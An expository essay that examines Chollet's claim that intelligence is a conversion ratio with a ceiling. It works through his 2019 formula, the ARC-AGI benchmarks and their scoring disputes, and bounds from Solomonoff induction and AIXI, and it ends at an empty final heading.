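# Does intelligence have a ceiling? Efficiency within a fixed design, and what changing the design can add

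## The dispute and the distinctions it rests on

Theorists of artificial intelligence disagree about whether intelligence has a ceiling. Some expect machines to keep getting more intelligent as long as engineers keep improving them. Others expect progress to level off near an upper limit, and a few think humans are already close to it. In 2026 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks (tests of learning on unfamiliar problems), argued for a ceiling in a post on X. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes the post's central claim: "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound."

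Chollet was objecting to talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000, which assumes that intelligence, like height, can always increase. He compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further polishing hardly changes it. On Towell's account, Chollet also thinks human intelligence is already near the limit. Machines will have advantages in speed, working memory and recall, but Chollet counts these as separate from intelligence, and as "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". Notebooks and databases are examples of such tools.

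The reply is that a different design can have a different bound. A system's design, or architecture, is the way its parts fit together: what it stores where, which steps can follow which, and what can inspect what. Perhaps human brains turn experience into understanding about as well as anything with their design could. A system with another design might still have a higher limit, and human efficiency would then be poor evidence about that system. Towell argues along these lines, and accepts that intelligence is unlike height and that gains shrink near an optimum, but traces the human bound to particular features of human thought, above all a narrow working memory.

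The dispute predates the post. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered an earlier attack by Chollet on the idea that a "seed AI" slightly better than humans at general problem-solving would design better AIs, which would design better ones still. The reply addressed only whether Chollet's arguments were valid and did not make the full case for an explosion. Chollet's objection already concerned definitions. In a clip from the AI Podcast, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he said that the notion of an intelligence explosion assumes an unstated definition of intelligence.

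Other sceptics dispute the intelligence explosion without claiming that intelligence has a ceiling. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the prediction that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, arguing that its defenders have not supported their assumptions about growth. Someone could accept his argument and still think that intelligence can rise slowly to far above human level, whereas Chollet's ball analogy implies that there is little room above human level, however fast progress is.

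### Skill and conversion efficiency

A conversion ratio compares a process's output with its inputs. Here the inputs are a system's priors (what it knows or assumes before it meets a task) and its experience of the task. The output is its skill at that task. Conversion efficiency is how much new skill the system gains from a given amount of priors and experience.

Suppose a woman who has played bridge every week for thirty years nearly always beats a man who took up the game this winter. She is more skilled. But if he reached a decent club standard in ten evenings and she needed three years, his conversion efficiency looks higher, and by Chollet's standard he is the more intelligent of the two, at least on this evidence. The evidence would be weaker if he grew up playing whist, a close relative of bridge, because some of his fast progress would then come from priors.

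In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) set out to define intelligence so that one could compare two systems with each other and with humans, and he expressed his definition as a formula. He has since applied the distinction between skill and intelligence to language models. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that people who read test scores as intelligence confuse the two, and he described language models as a big "interpolative memory", a store that fills in the gaps between examples it already holds.

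A ceiling on conversion efficiency does not put a ceiling on skill. A machine with human efficiency would learn exactly as much from each hour of practice as a person does, but if it could practise for the equivalent of ten thousand years, it would acquire skills no person has. Superhuman performance, even on every task tested, therefore does not refute Chollet's claim about efficiency.

### Networks, systems and resources

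A neural network is a long calculation made of many simple steps. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple rule, such as replacing anything negative with zero. Layers of these units feed into further layers. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired output, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word or piece of a word. Developers call this long first stage pre-training. Shorter rounds of post-training then shape how the model behaves.

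Most large language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer lets every position in the text draw information from earlier positions, taking more from those that the weights make relevant. After a fixed number of layers, the network produces the next word, adds it to the text and starts again. A recurrent network instead reads the text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. The two differ in network architecture, the design of the neural network alone. The Microsoft Research podcast episode *Will machines ever be intelligent?* discusses a larger difference of the same kind, between transformers and the brain. The brain learns continuously, while a language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use after training.

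The network usually has other software around it. A harness is the program that controls which tools a model can use, what information it keeps between steps, and how its context, the text available to it at a given moment, is managed. The system architecture is the network together with its memory, search and checking procedures. Similarly, a student who takes an exam with scrap paper, a textbook and half an hour to check the answers will get a different mark than the same student without these. The student's brain is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the system.

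Changes at this outer level can matter in practice. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 22* warns users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that they lose a lot of performance if they let the program compress its context automatically whenever it fills up, and recommends a guide to managing the context by hand. The advice comes with no measurements, so it supports only the point that one trained model can do better or worse depending on the setup around it.

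Resources, which include model size, data, computing steps and speed, can grow while the design stays the same. If the cooks in a restaurant never taste a dish before it leaves the kitchen, the owner can add resources by hiring more cooks and buying bigger pans. Letting a cook taste the sauce and send it back to the stove changes the design, because one part of the kitchen can now inspect and correct the work of another. Without tasting, extra cooks would make more sauce but still not discover that it needs salt.

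Much of the optimism about AI has rested on increasing resources. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for the claim that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On such a curve, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying resources by the same factor, say ten. Returns diminish steeply, but there is no ceiling, because a logarithm eventually exceeds any given number. By contrast, 1 − 1/*n* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99 as *n* goes from 2 to 10 to 100, but it never reaches 1. Chollet's ball behaves like this second curve. Because returns diminish on both curves, diminishing returns alone are not enough to decide between the two views.

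Chollet thinks the emphasis on resources misled the field. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* he credits falling computing costs with much of the progress of the 2010s, but says that the focus on ever-larger models blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence. He expects the next advances to come from systems that adapt to new problems and work out solutions for themselves, which sounds like a change of design. This can be reconciled with his ball comparison if he thinks present machines are far less round than people and that new designs will bring them up towards the human level.

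Changes in design and changes in resources are not always easy to separate. A language model can write out intermediate text and read it back while working towards an answer, which is called chain of thought. Allowing this changes the design, because later steps can use the results of earlier ones, whereas letting the model write twice as much changes its resources. An experimenter who does both at once will have trouble telling which produced the gain.

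### Absolute and design-relative bounds

An absolute bound is a limit that no design could exceed. A design-relative bound is the best performance any program could reach on a given design. "Program" here means whatever can vary while the design stays fixed, such as the weights of a transformer or the habits and methods a human brain could acquire.

Engines have bounds of both kinds, and their efficiency is also a conversion ratio, of useful work out to heat in. Under the laws of thermodynamics, no engine running between a hot source at temperature *T*h and surroundings at *T*c (both in kelvin) can convert more than 1 − *T*c/*T*h of the heat into work. With combustion at 2,400 K and surroundings at 300 K, that is about 88%. An idealised petrol engine that compresses its air to a tenth of the starting volume is limited by its design to about 60%. Better oil and finer machining can bring a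 real engine closer to that 60% but never past it. A new engine that compresses the air to a fourteenth has a limit of about 65%, while the absolute bound stays at 88%.

The same relation holds in general. Fix a set of tasks and a way of scoring them, and write *V*(*p*, *d*) for the score of program *p* on design *d*. The design-relative bound is

*B*(*d*) = the highest value of *V*(*p*, *d*) over all programs *p* that can run on *d*.

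The absolute bound *A*, if there is one, is the lowest ceiling that no design's *B*(*d*) exceeds. A better program narrows the gap between a system's score and *B*(*d*), but only a new design can narrow the gap between *B*(*d*) and *A*. Knowing that the first gap is small gives no information about the second.

In the passage Towell quotes, Chollet asserts a bound but does not tie it to any particular design, so he could be speaking of *A*. Towell partly reads him that way and names Solomonoff induction as the theoretical optimum. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable explanation of the data, and it is not specific to any brain or machine. On this reading, Chollet's post makes the strong claim that humans are already close to the limit for all possible minds.

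The milder reading, that the human brain is close to the best its own design allows, is a reconstruction. Chollet's quoted words do not imply it, but it has support elsewhere, some of it from him. In another clip from the AI Podcast, *What is Intelligence?*, he says that intelligent systems have some generality but always specialise in one category of problems, and that people find certain things easy to learn because they are hard-coded to learn them. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a blogger's commentary on the 2019 paper, gives examples of what people are not specialised for and do badly, such as solving problems in four dimensions and finding the longest path through a set of points. Towell calls the human bound "niche-specific" and appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no algorithm is best across all possible problems.

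The No Free Lunch theorem supports the reply less than Towell wants. It makes a bound relative to a set of problems, not to a design. For a fixed set of problems, such as those of the actual world, there may well be a best way of learning to solve them, and the theorem doesn't settle whether human brains come near it. Critics need evidence that another design has a higher limit on the *same* problems.

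If Chollet meant the milder reading, his claim is much easier to believe, but his conclusion about future AI no longer follows from it, because future AI need not share the brain's design.

Some of the disagreement is also about words. Chollet places working memory and speed outside intelligence, so by his definition a machine that gained a vast working memory would be better equipped but no more intelligent. Towell would say that such a machine can think thoughts that people cannot, though the two might agree about everything the machine could do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the single scale of intelligence and expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. How close such an AI is to the ceiling may differ for each ability.

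### Three questions that decide the matter

Some definitions of intelligence imply an upper bound. Hector Zenil of King's College London, interviewed in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction, together with flawless prediction wherever prediction is possible. Intelligence in this sense has a maximum, because nothing can improve on flawless performance and no predictor can foresee truly random events. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, suspects that whether there is a bound depends on the domain. He thinks a good chess player can follow most of what the superhuman program AlphaZero does. He is less sure about Go, where he can't tell whether a famous move by the program AlphaGo is beyond human understanding or belongs to a style that experts can learn.

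Chollet thinks humans are close to the ceiling. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why do people think humans are stupid* argues that humans probably have about the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation, because earlier hominids were only slightly less clever and went millions of years without building one. This is a fair reason to doubt that evolution stopped at the ceiling, but it doesn't show how far below it humans are, since the minimum needed for a civilisation could itself be close to the ceiling.

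*Does a new design move the ceiling?* Designers of any machine face trade-offs. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay on how fast AI could improve itself, gives the example of cars, where extra mass makes a car safer but uses more fuel. Within one technology, a designer can only choose a point along that trade-off, while a new technology sometimes improves both properties at once. To test whether the same is true of minds, an experimenter has to change what a system can store, search or check while holding its resources constant, and then see whether it solves problems that the old design couldn't solve with any amount of further training.

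## Intelligence as a conversion ratio

Chollet's 2026 description of intelligence as a conversion ratio condenses his formula from 2019. He meant the formula as a quantity that researchers could measure and try to raise, not as the one true definition of intelligence. He thought the usual measure, skill at particular tasks, had misled them. For example, IBM's chess program beat the world champion in 1997, but neither the program nor what its builders had learned was much use outside board games.

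His definition attributes intelligence to a learner and skill to what the learner produces. The learner, or "intelligent system", takes in experience and produces a "skill program", a fixed procedure for doing the task. An engineer who writes a chess program is an intelligent system in this sense. The chess program is the result of her thinking and has no intelligence of its own. In machine learning, the training procedure is the learner and the finished network is the skill program.

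### The terms of the formula

For a single task, the formula multiplies the skill reached by the difficulty of generalizing, then divides by everything the learner had to go on:

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full version weights each task and averages over all of them:

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ Pr(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

The *scope* is the set of tasks. For each task, *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and *ω* is the value of reaching that level. Someone interested in human-like intelligence would give high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to the rest. *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of lessons and feedback, and Pr(*C*) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the learner up to *θ*, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets roughly half the credit.

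The remaining terms depend on program length. *H*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A million alternating ones and zeros have a small *H*, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips need a program about a million bits long, which lists them. *H*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *y* as input, so it is small if *y* contains most of the information needed to produce *x*. In the definitions below, "solution" means the shortest program that does the task well enough, and "training answer" means the shortest program that would have done perfectly on the training examples.

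**Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write after seeing both the training answer and the learner's initial state:

*GD* = *H*(solution | training answer, initial learner) / *H*(solution)

Chollet illustrates this difficulty with labeled points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it mislabels a new point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the shortest rule had also worked on the new point, the difficulty would have been zero, and the task would have added nothing to the learner's intelligence score.

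**Priors** are the share of the solution already present in the learner at the start:

*P* = [*H*(solution) − *H*(solution | initial learner)] / *H*(solution)

Only knowledge relevant to the task counts as priors. A learner that has memorised an encyclopaedia has low priors for a maze game if nothing in the encyclopaedia helps with mazes.

**Experience** adds up, step by step, how much each new piece of data could have told the learner about the solution:

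*E* = sum over steps of [*H*(solution | learner so far) − *H*(solution | learner so far, new data)] / *H*(solution)

A learner's experience includes only the lessons it needs to absorb everything useful, even if the course continues. That might be ten lessons for a fast learner and a hundred for a slow one. Generalization difficulty and priors always lie between 0 and 1, but experience can go far above 1, because a clue the learner fails to absorb is counted again when it reappears.

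The formula leaves out computing time and energy, though Chollet mentions them as possible additions. His later view that speed is separate from intelligence is therefore consistent with it. Working memory is harder to exclude, because the formula depends only on what goes into a learner and what comes out. If a larger working memory let a system reach the same skill from fewer examples, its score would rise, and it would be more intelligent by the 2019 definition. Chollet writes in the paper that the definition "encompasses meta-learning priors, memory, and fluid intelligence". This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 post, which treats working memory as a separate advantage.

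### A simplified example

For example, two systems might reach the same skill on one task. If the value, the skill and the curriculum probability are all set to 1, only the fraction remains. The generalization difficulty is 0.8, and both systems have priors of 0.3. The quick learner uses 0.5 units of experience and the slow learner uses 4.7.

Quick learner: 0.8 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 1.0

Slow learner: 0.8 / (0.3 + 4.7) = 0.16

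An exam at the end would show no difference between them, but by this measure the quick learner is about six times as intelligent. The slow one had to receive the equivalent of the whole solution nearly five times over before it caught on. (These are invented figures that keep the division easy. Under the exact definitions, priors of 0.3 would leave a difficulty of at most about 0.7, since difficulty counts only what the priors don't already cover.)

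Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a real learner. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether some of those will ever stop running. No computable function can even approximate *H* to within a fixed distance for all strings, as Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence*.

Gurevich also objects that program length depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because switching languages changes every length by at most a constant. But the constant can be huge, and Chollet's terms are ratios of program lengths. In Gurevich's example, a task has a difficulty of 1/100 in one language. In another language, where every program is a million symbols longer, its difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost exactly 1.

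The same change of language also changes the scores in the example above. Say the solution is 100 symbols long, and the new language requires a million-symbol preamble before every program. The preambles cancel out of priors and experience, which are differences between lengths, but not out of the difficulty. The two scores rise from 1.0 and 0.16 to about 12,500 and 2,000. In this case the quick learner still scores 6.25 times as much as the slow one, but the scores themselves mean very little. Measuring how far humans are from the maximum on this scale therefore requires choosing a language first. Gurevich accepts that one could, in principle, choose a language with little built-in information. He thinks the mathematics serves Chollet better as inspiration than as a foundation, and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it.

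### Puzzles as a substitute for the formula

Chollet addressed this in practice with a test that holds most of the terms steady. If all test-takers start with similar priors, see the same few examples and face only new tasks, whoever solves more of them is probably converting information into skill more efficiently.

In the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker then sees one more input grid and has three attempts to draw the matching output cell by cell. The rules use only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which humans seem to have from birth or soon after. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, as well as small numbers and simple geometry.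 The tasks use no language or cultural symbols. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept this format but made the rules harder to work out. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaced the puzzles with small games.

| Term in the formula | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Static grid puzzles | Turn-based games without instructions |
| Priors | Core Knowledge | Core Knowledge |
| Experience | A few worked examples | Whatever the player finds out by acting |
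| Generalization difficulty | Every task is new, but nobody puts a number on how new | Every game is new, again without a number |
| Score | Share of tasks solved | Actions used, compared with human players |

ARC-AGI-1 therefore measures skill when information is limited, not the conversion ratio itself. Chollet listed the all-or-nothing score among the test's weaknesses and suggested a better scoring method, in which the test-taker keeps asking for new examples until it can answer reliably, and is scored on how much feedback it needed.

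The rationing later broke down. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, says in its launch report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it believes leading models have overfitted to both earlier versions. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this for millions of tasks. The foundation's evidence is modest but suggestive. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. If the foundation is right, such a model has had a great deal of practice before the test, and a score that assumes it has seen only a few examples will overstate its intelligence.

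### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's 2019 suggestion. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning, then complete several increasingly difficult levels. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, expresses the hope that counting actions will allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between humans and AI. For people, only first attempts count, because a second run would partly measure memory of the first, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 preview 30 day learnings* explains.

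The score for a level compares *a*, the number of actions the AI took, with *h*, the number taken by a typical human who finished that level:

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

With a human baseline of 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The squaring is deliberate. Without it, a system that blundered about for twice as long as a person would still get half marks. (The equation in the launch report squares the cap as well, which would allow 1.32. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* puts the maximum at 1.15, and *VISTA* (2026), a paper on playing these games with a visual harness, applies the cap after squaring too.)

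Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15, so an AI that finishes only the first four can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final result is the average over all games.

*ARC-AGI-3* calls it an "opinionated decision" to let one count stand for data, time, computing and risk. The count doesn't include thinking, so a model can reason for hours between moves, or run calculations with its own tools, without losing a point. This fits the 2019 formula, which has no term for computing either, but a high score shows only that a model uses experience efficiently, not how much thinking it needs.

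The scores also give little information about how much room there is above human level. A level score reaches its cap when the AI uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so an AI that saves 70% scores no higher than one that saves 7%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is already in this range on most levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of them. Raw action counts would be more informative, but even a player who knows everything about a level needs some minimum number of moves to finish it. The launch report estimates this minimum for its games and compares it with the best first attempts by humans. The difference is the number of extra actions it takes to find out how a game works, and better learning can reduce only those.

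### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The foundation states that humans can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, which does not imply that a typical person can. A game qualified if at least two of about ten members of the public finished it on their first try. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the 25 public games that total 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of fourteen solved another. The public games are also designed to be easier than the private ones used for official scores.

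Efficiency scores lower the human average further. If ten people try a level and five finish it, in 20, 25, 30, 45 and 60 actions, the baseline is the middle finisher's 30. The two fastest players score the maximum of 115%, the middle one scores 100%, and the other two finishers score 44% and 25%. The five who gave up score zero. The group averages 40%, even though the level counts as fully solvable by humans and an AI that finishes it in 30 actions scores 100%.

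The launch report gives no average human score on this scale, and critics have objected to how it compares humans with AI. The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would guarantee the result. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, and warned that humans and machines were not on the same scale. ARC Prize has since moved to the median, a less strict baseline, partly because one lucky early choice could decide a record run. It says the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes a similar complaint about ARC-AGI-2, arguing that its listed human score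 of 100% should be about 53%.

The criticism of the presentation is fair, but it doesn't explain away the early AI results, because even a human average of 40% would have been far above the best model's 0.5% at release. The baseline may also err in the other direction, since people trying to save moves might have set a tougher one. Testers earned $5 for each game they finished, however many moves they used, and the instructions given to both people and models did not ask them to save moves.

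### Whether this is intelligence

Gurevich doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, although he finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. He put the definition to Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) argues that because children learn better than adults, the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up, which is not how anyone uses the word.

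A defender can answer that adults know more, and that Chollet counts knowledge as skill rather than intelligence. Psychologists have long made a similar distinction between fluid intelligence, which handles new problems, and crystallized intelligence, which is what a person has already learned. On that view it isn't absurd for one to fall while the other rises. Chen also asks how to rank two students when one learns faster at first and the other overtakes near the end. Chollet's rule is to fix a level of skill in advance and see who reaches it with less experience, though choosing a different level may reverse the ranking. Chen is wrong that the definition assumes unlimited data, because it divides by experience, so needing more data to reach the same skill lowers the score.

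Chollet can also reply that he was proposing a useful measure and never claimed to capture the everyday meaning of "intelligence". But that reply weakens his later argument, because a ceiling on one technical ratio is not a ceiling on most of what the everyday word covers. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares Chollet's measure with one based on performance and another based on human ability tests, and concludes that they are three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one.

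The best-known alternative comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they condensed some 70 definitions into one sentence, which Chollet quotes: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This definition does not divide by priors or experience, so a machine that did well everywhere would count as highly intelligent even if its success came from vast training, speed or a large memory. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single absolute scale for all agents, human or not, while Chollet thinks the only workable scale is one based on the range of tasks relevant to humans.

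The choice of yardstick can also be criticised. Chollet says that the value a person puts on each task is entirely subjective, and he allows fair comparisons only between systems that can learn the same tasks. People will look good when judged on tasks that people can learn. They would do worse at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads or planning decades ahead, both kinds of task that he says the human mind is not adapted for. He replies that a measure has to start from some set of tasks, and that we have no meaningful understanding of any other set. This is reasonable for building a test, but a comparison restricted to shared tasks leaves out a machine's ability to learn something that no human could, which is what critics expect from a new design. Chollet did allow for that ability in 2019, when he wrote that a system with a broader scope would have intelligence beyond that of humans,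 and that there is "no *a priori* reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound".

Priors are the hardest term to pin down in practice. Chollet calls it impractical to quantify them fully and recommends comparing only systems that start from similar ones. He also says that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. Taken strictly, this would rule out most of the systems tested today, since a language model has read much of the internet. Whether that reading counts as priors depends on what we treat as the learner. If the learner is the training procedure, the reading is experience, a term that can grow without limit. If the learner is the finished model meeting a new game, the reading is part of its priors, a term that can never exceed 1. The formula therefore gives different answers for the same machine. The same problem arises for humans,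 since evolution could count as either experience or priors.

*ARC-AGI-3* tries to get around this by using games so new that prior knowledge hardly helps. It describes a check, borrowed from the mathematics of program length, for whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too alike. The private games also deliberately differ from the public ones. This makes it harder to prepare, but it doesn't measure how much a given model already knows.

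Finally, the benchmark may only measure skill at one kind of puzzle. In 2019 Chollet conceded that nobody had shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else, and that his hopes for it might prove as mistaken as the earlier hope that chess would reveal how people think. Similar tests do predict how well people do at other mental tasks, which gave him some reason for optimism, but that correlation need not hold for machines. The program that won the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through hand-written operations, a score that overstates its intelligence relative to a person's.

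The foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that the earlier tests proved useful when AI scores on them rose between late 2024 and late 2025, just as models became useful for programming. This evidence is a single coincidence in timing, reported by the people who run the test. What the new games measure is also disputed. The designers meant them to test reasoning rather than visual perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) has the subtitle "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". The foundation's counter-evidence is a game on which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% once researchers at Duke University gave it a hand-built harness, which suggests that the model could already read the grid. But the harness also let the model run code on earlier frames, which may have handled some of the perception for it.

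## What an upper bound on efficiency would be

Suppose a host hides a prize in one of 1,024 numbered boxes, each equally likely, and a contestant has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. The best questions split the remaining boxes in half ("Is the number above 512?"). Ten such questions always find the prize, because 2^10 = 1,024, and no strategy needs fewer than ten on average. Guessing a single box occasionally ends a game early, but it makes the other games longer. A contestant who needs 12 questions on average is 10/12, or about 83%, efficient, and nobody can get above 100%.

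Now suppose the host only uses boxes whose numbers are multiples of 64. A contestant who thinks of the boxes one by one may never notice, but one who thinks in multiples can learn this from earlier shows. Knowing it leaves only 16 candidates, so four questions are enough. Both limits are real, but a better representation of the problem lowered the limit from ten questions to four.

The new representation helps only because it matches what the host does. If the host used every box equally often, no representation would bring the average below ten. The new one contains knowledge about the host that saves six questions here, and Chollet's formula would count that knowledge as part of the contestant's priors or experience.

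A change of design can also help without any such knowledge. A contestant who can name only one box per question needs about 512 questions on average, and practice won't help. Allowing questions about groups of boxes cuts the average to ten, although the contestant has learned nothing new about the host. In the original game, 512 is a design-relative bound and ten is an absolute one.

### Solomonoff induction

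Outside a game show, a learner has no list of boxes to choose from. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a list that covers nearly everything: all the computer programs that could have produced the data. Solomonoff induction weights each program by its length. Imagine feeding a computer a string of coin flips as its program. The chance of hitting on a particular 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024, and each extra bit halves the chance. The starting probability of some data *x* is the chance that the output of such a random program begins with *x*:

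*ξ*(*x*) = sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

To predict the next digit, the method discards every program that contradicts the data so far, then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that predict each possible digit. After 01010101, the short program "repeat 01" outweighs longer programs that print the same eight digits and then do something else.

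Solomonoff later proved that the method makes only a limited amount of error, even on an endless sequence. For sequences of zeros and ones, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the limit as

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · *H*(source) + a constant

The error is the gap between the predicted and the true probability of the next digit. The source is the process that generates the data, and *H* is again the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Since ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35, ignoring the constant, the squared errors for a source with a 100-bit program add up to at most about 35. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to this sum, so on average at most about 139 errors of that size can occur, however long the sequence runs.

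The reason is easiest to see when the source always produces the same sequence. Its 100-bit program alone gives that sequence a starting probability of at least 1 in 2^100. This probability is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor gives, one after another, to the digits that occur. The product halves each time the predictor gives the correct digit only a 50% chance, so this can happen at most 100 times.

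The method does well even against a predictor that already knows the source. If that predictor is expected to make 10,000 mistakes on a 100-bit source, a formula from Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* limits the extra mistakes to about 1,250, again apart from a constant. Hutter considers the problem of predicting sequences solved if one ignores the computation required. This makes Solomonoff induction the best candidate for the absolute bound that Towell attributes to Chollet.

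Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, however. Adding up the weights runs into the same obstacle as calculating *H*, so a computer can only approximate the total, with no way to tell how close the approximation is. The best predictor anyone could build may therefore fall well short of it.

The guarantee also depends on the reference machine, the computer for which the programs are written. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant, but with the million-symbol preamble from Gurevich's objection, the limit on total squared error rises to about 350,000. A predictor that learned nothing and gave every digit a 50% chance would stay within that limit for nearly 1.4 million digits, so the guarantee doesn't show that a predictor has learned anything before then.

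A predictor that is close to ideal on average can still fail badly in some worlds. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors that almost match Solomonoff's. A small gap in overall fit adds little error on average across possible worlds, with simple worlds counting for more. But in a single world, the extra error can grow in proportion to 2^*H*, where *H* is the length of that world's shortest program.

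Their proof modifies a good predictor so that it guesses 50/50 for 10,000 digits after one particular opening run, to which Solomonoff's method gives a chance of about one in a million. This hardly affects the predictor's average performance, because the opening almost never occurs. In a world that always starts with that opening, though, the predictor does no better than chance for the next 10,000 digits. In terms of Chollet's comparison, a ball can be almost perfectly round on average and still have a deep dent. Evidence that people learn efficiently on familiar kinds of problem doesn't rule out that they learn inefficiently on some other kind, though it is no evidence that they do.

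### From prediction to action

Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, to an agent that also acts and receives rewards. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be its environment and that fits everything that has happened so far. It weights these programs by length as before, works out the expected total reward of each course of action, and takes the first step of the one with the highest total. Hutter called it "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

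A predictor receives the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent never observes what would have happened if it had acted differently. Hutter acknowledged that no agent can have a guarantee as strong as the one for prediction. He used a weaker property instead, Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

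Leike and Hutter later showed that this property means little, because every way of behaving is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. They also constructed reference machines on which AIXI itself behaves badly. For any computable routine, such as always turning left, there is a machine on which AIXI initially assigns a high probability to receiving zero reward forever once it departs from the routine. As long as the routine brings moderate reward, AIXI never tries anything else, so it never discovers that the prediction was wrong. Its score on Legg and Hutter's scale of intelligence, measured on another machine, can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory". Their reference machines are contrived, and a natural one might avoid the problem, but they report that nobody has found a way to single out a natural one.

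Even a well-behaved AIXI would not be the best agent on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with knowledge of Earth can outperform it there, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Chollet's formula discounts this initial knowledge as priors, even though it would matter to a passenger.

Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is impossible to compute, so Hutter also designed a computable version. By his ordering of intelligence, it beats any agent that uses a program of at most *l* bits and at most *t* computing steps per move. But it needs on the order of *t* · 2^*l* steps per move. For programs of only 100 bits, that is about 10^30 times the limit for the agents it is compared with, so the result leaves open what the best agent within those limits would be.

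### What No Free Lunch implies

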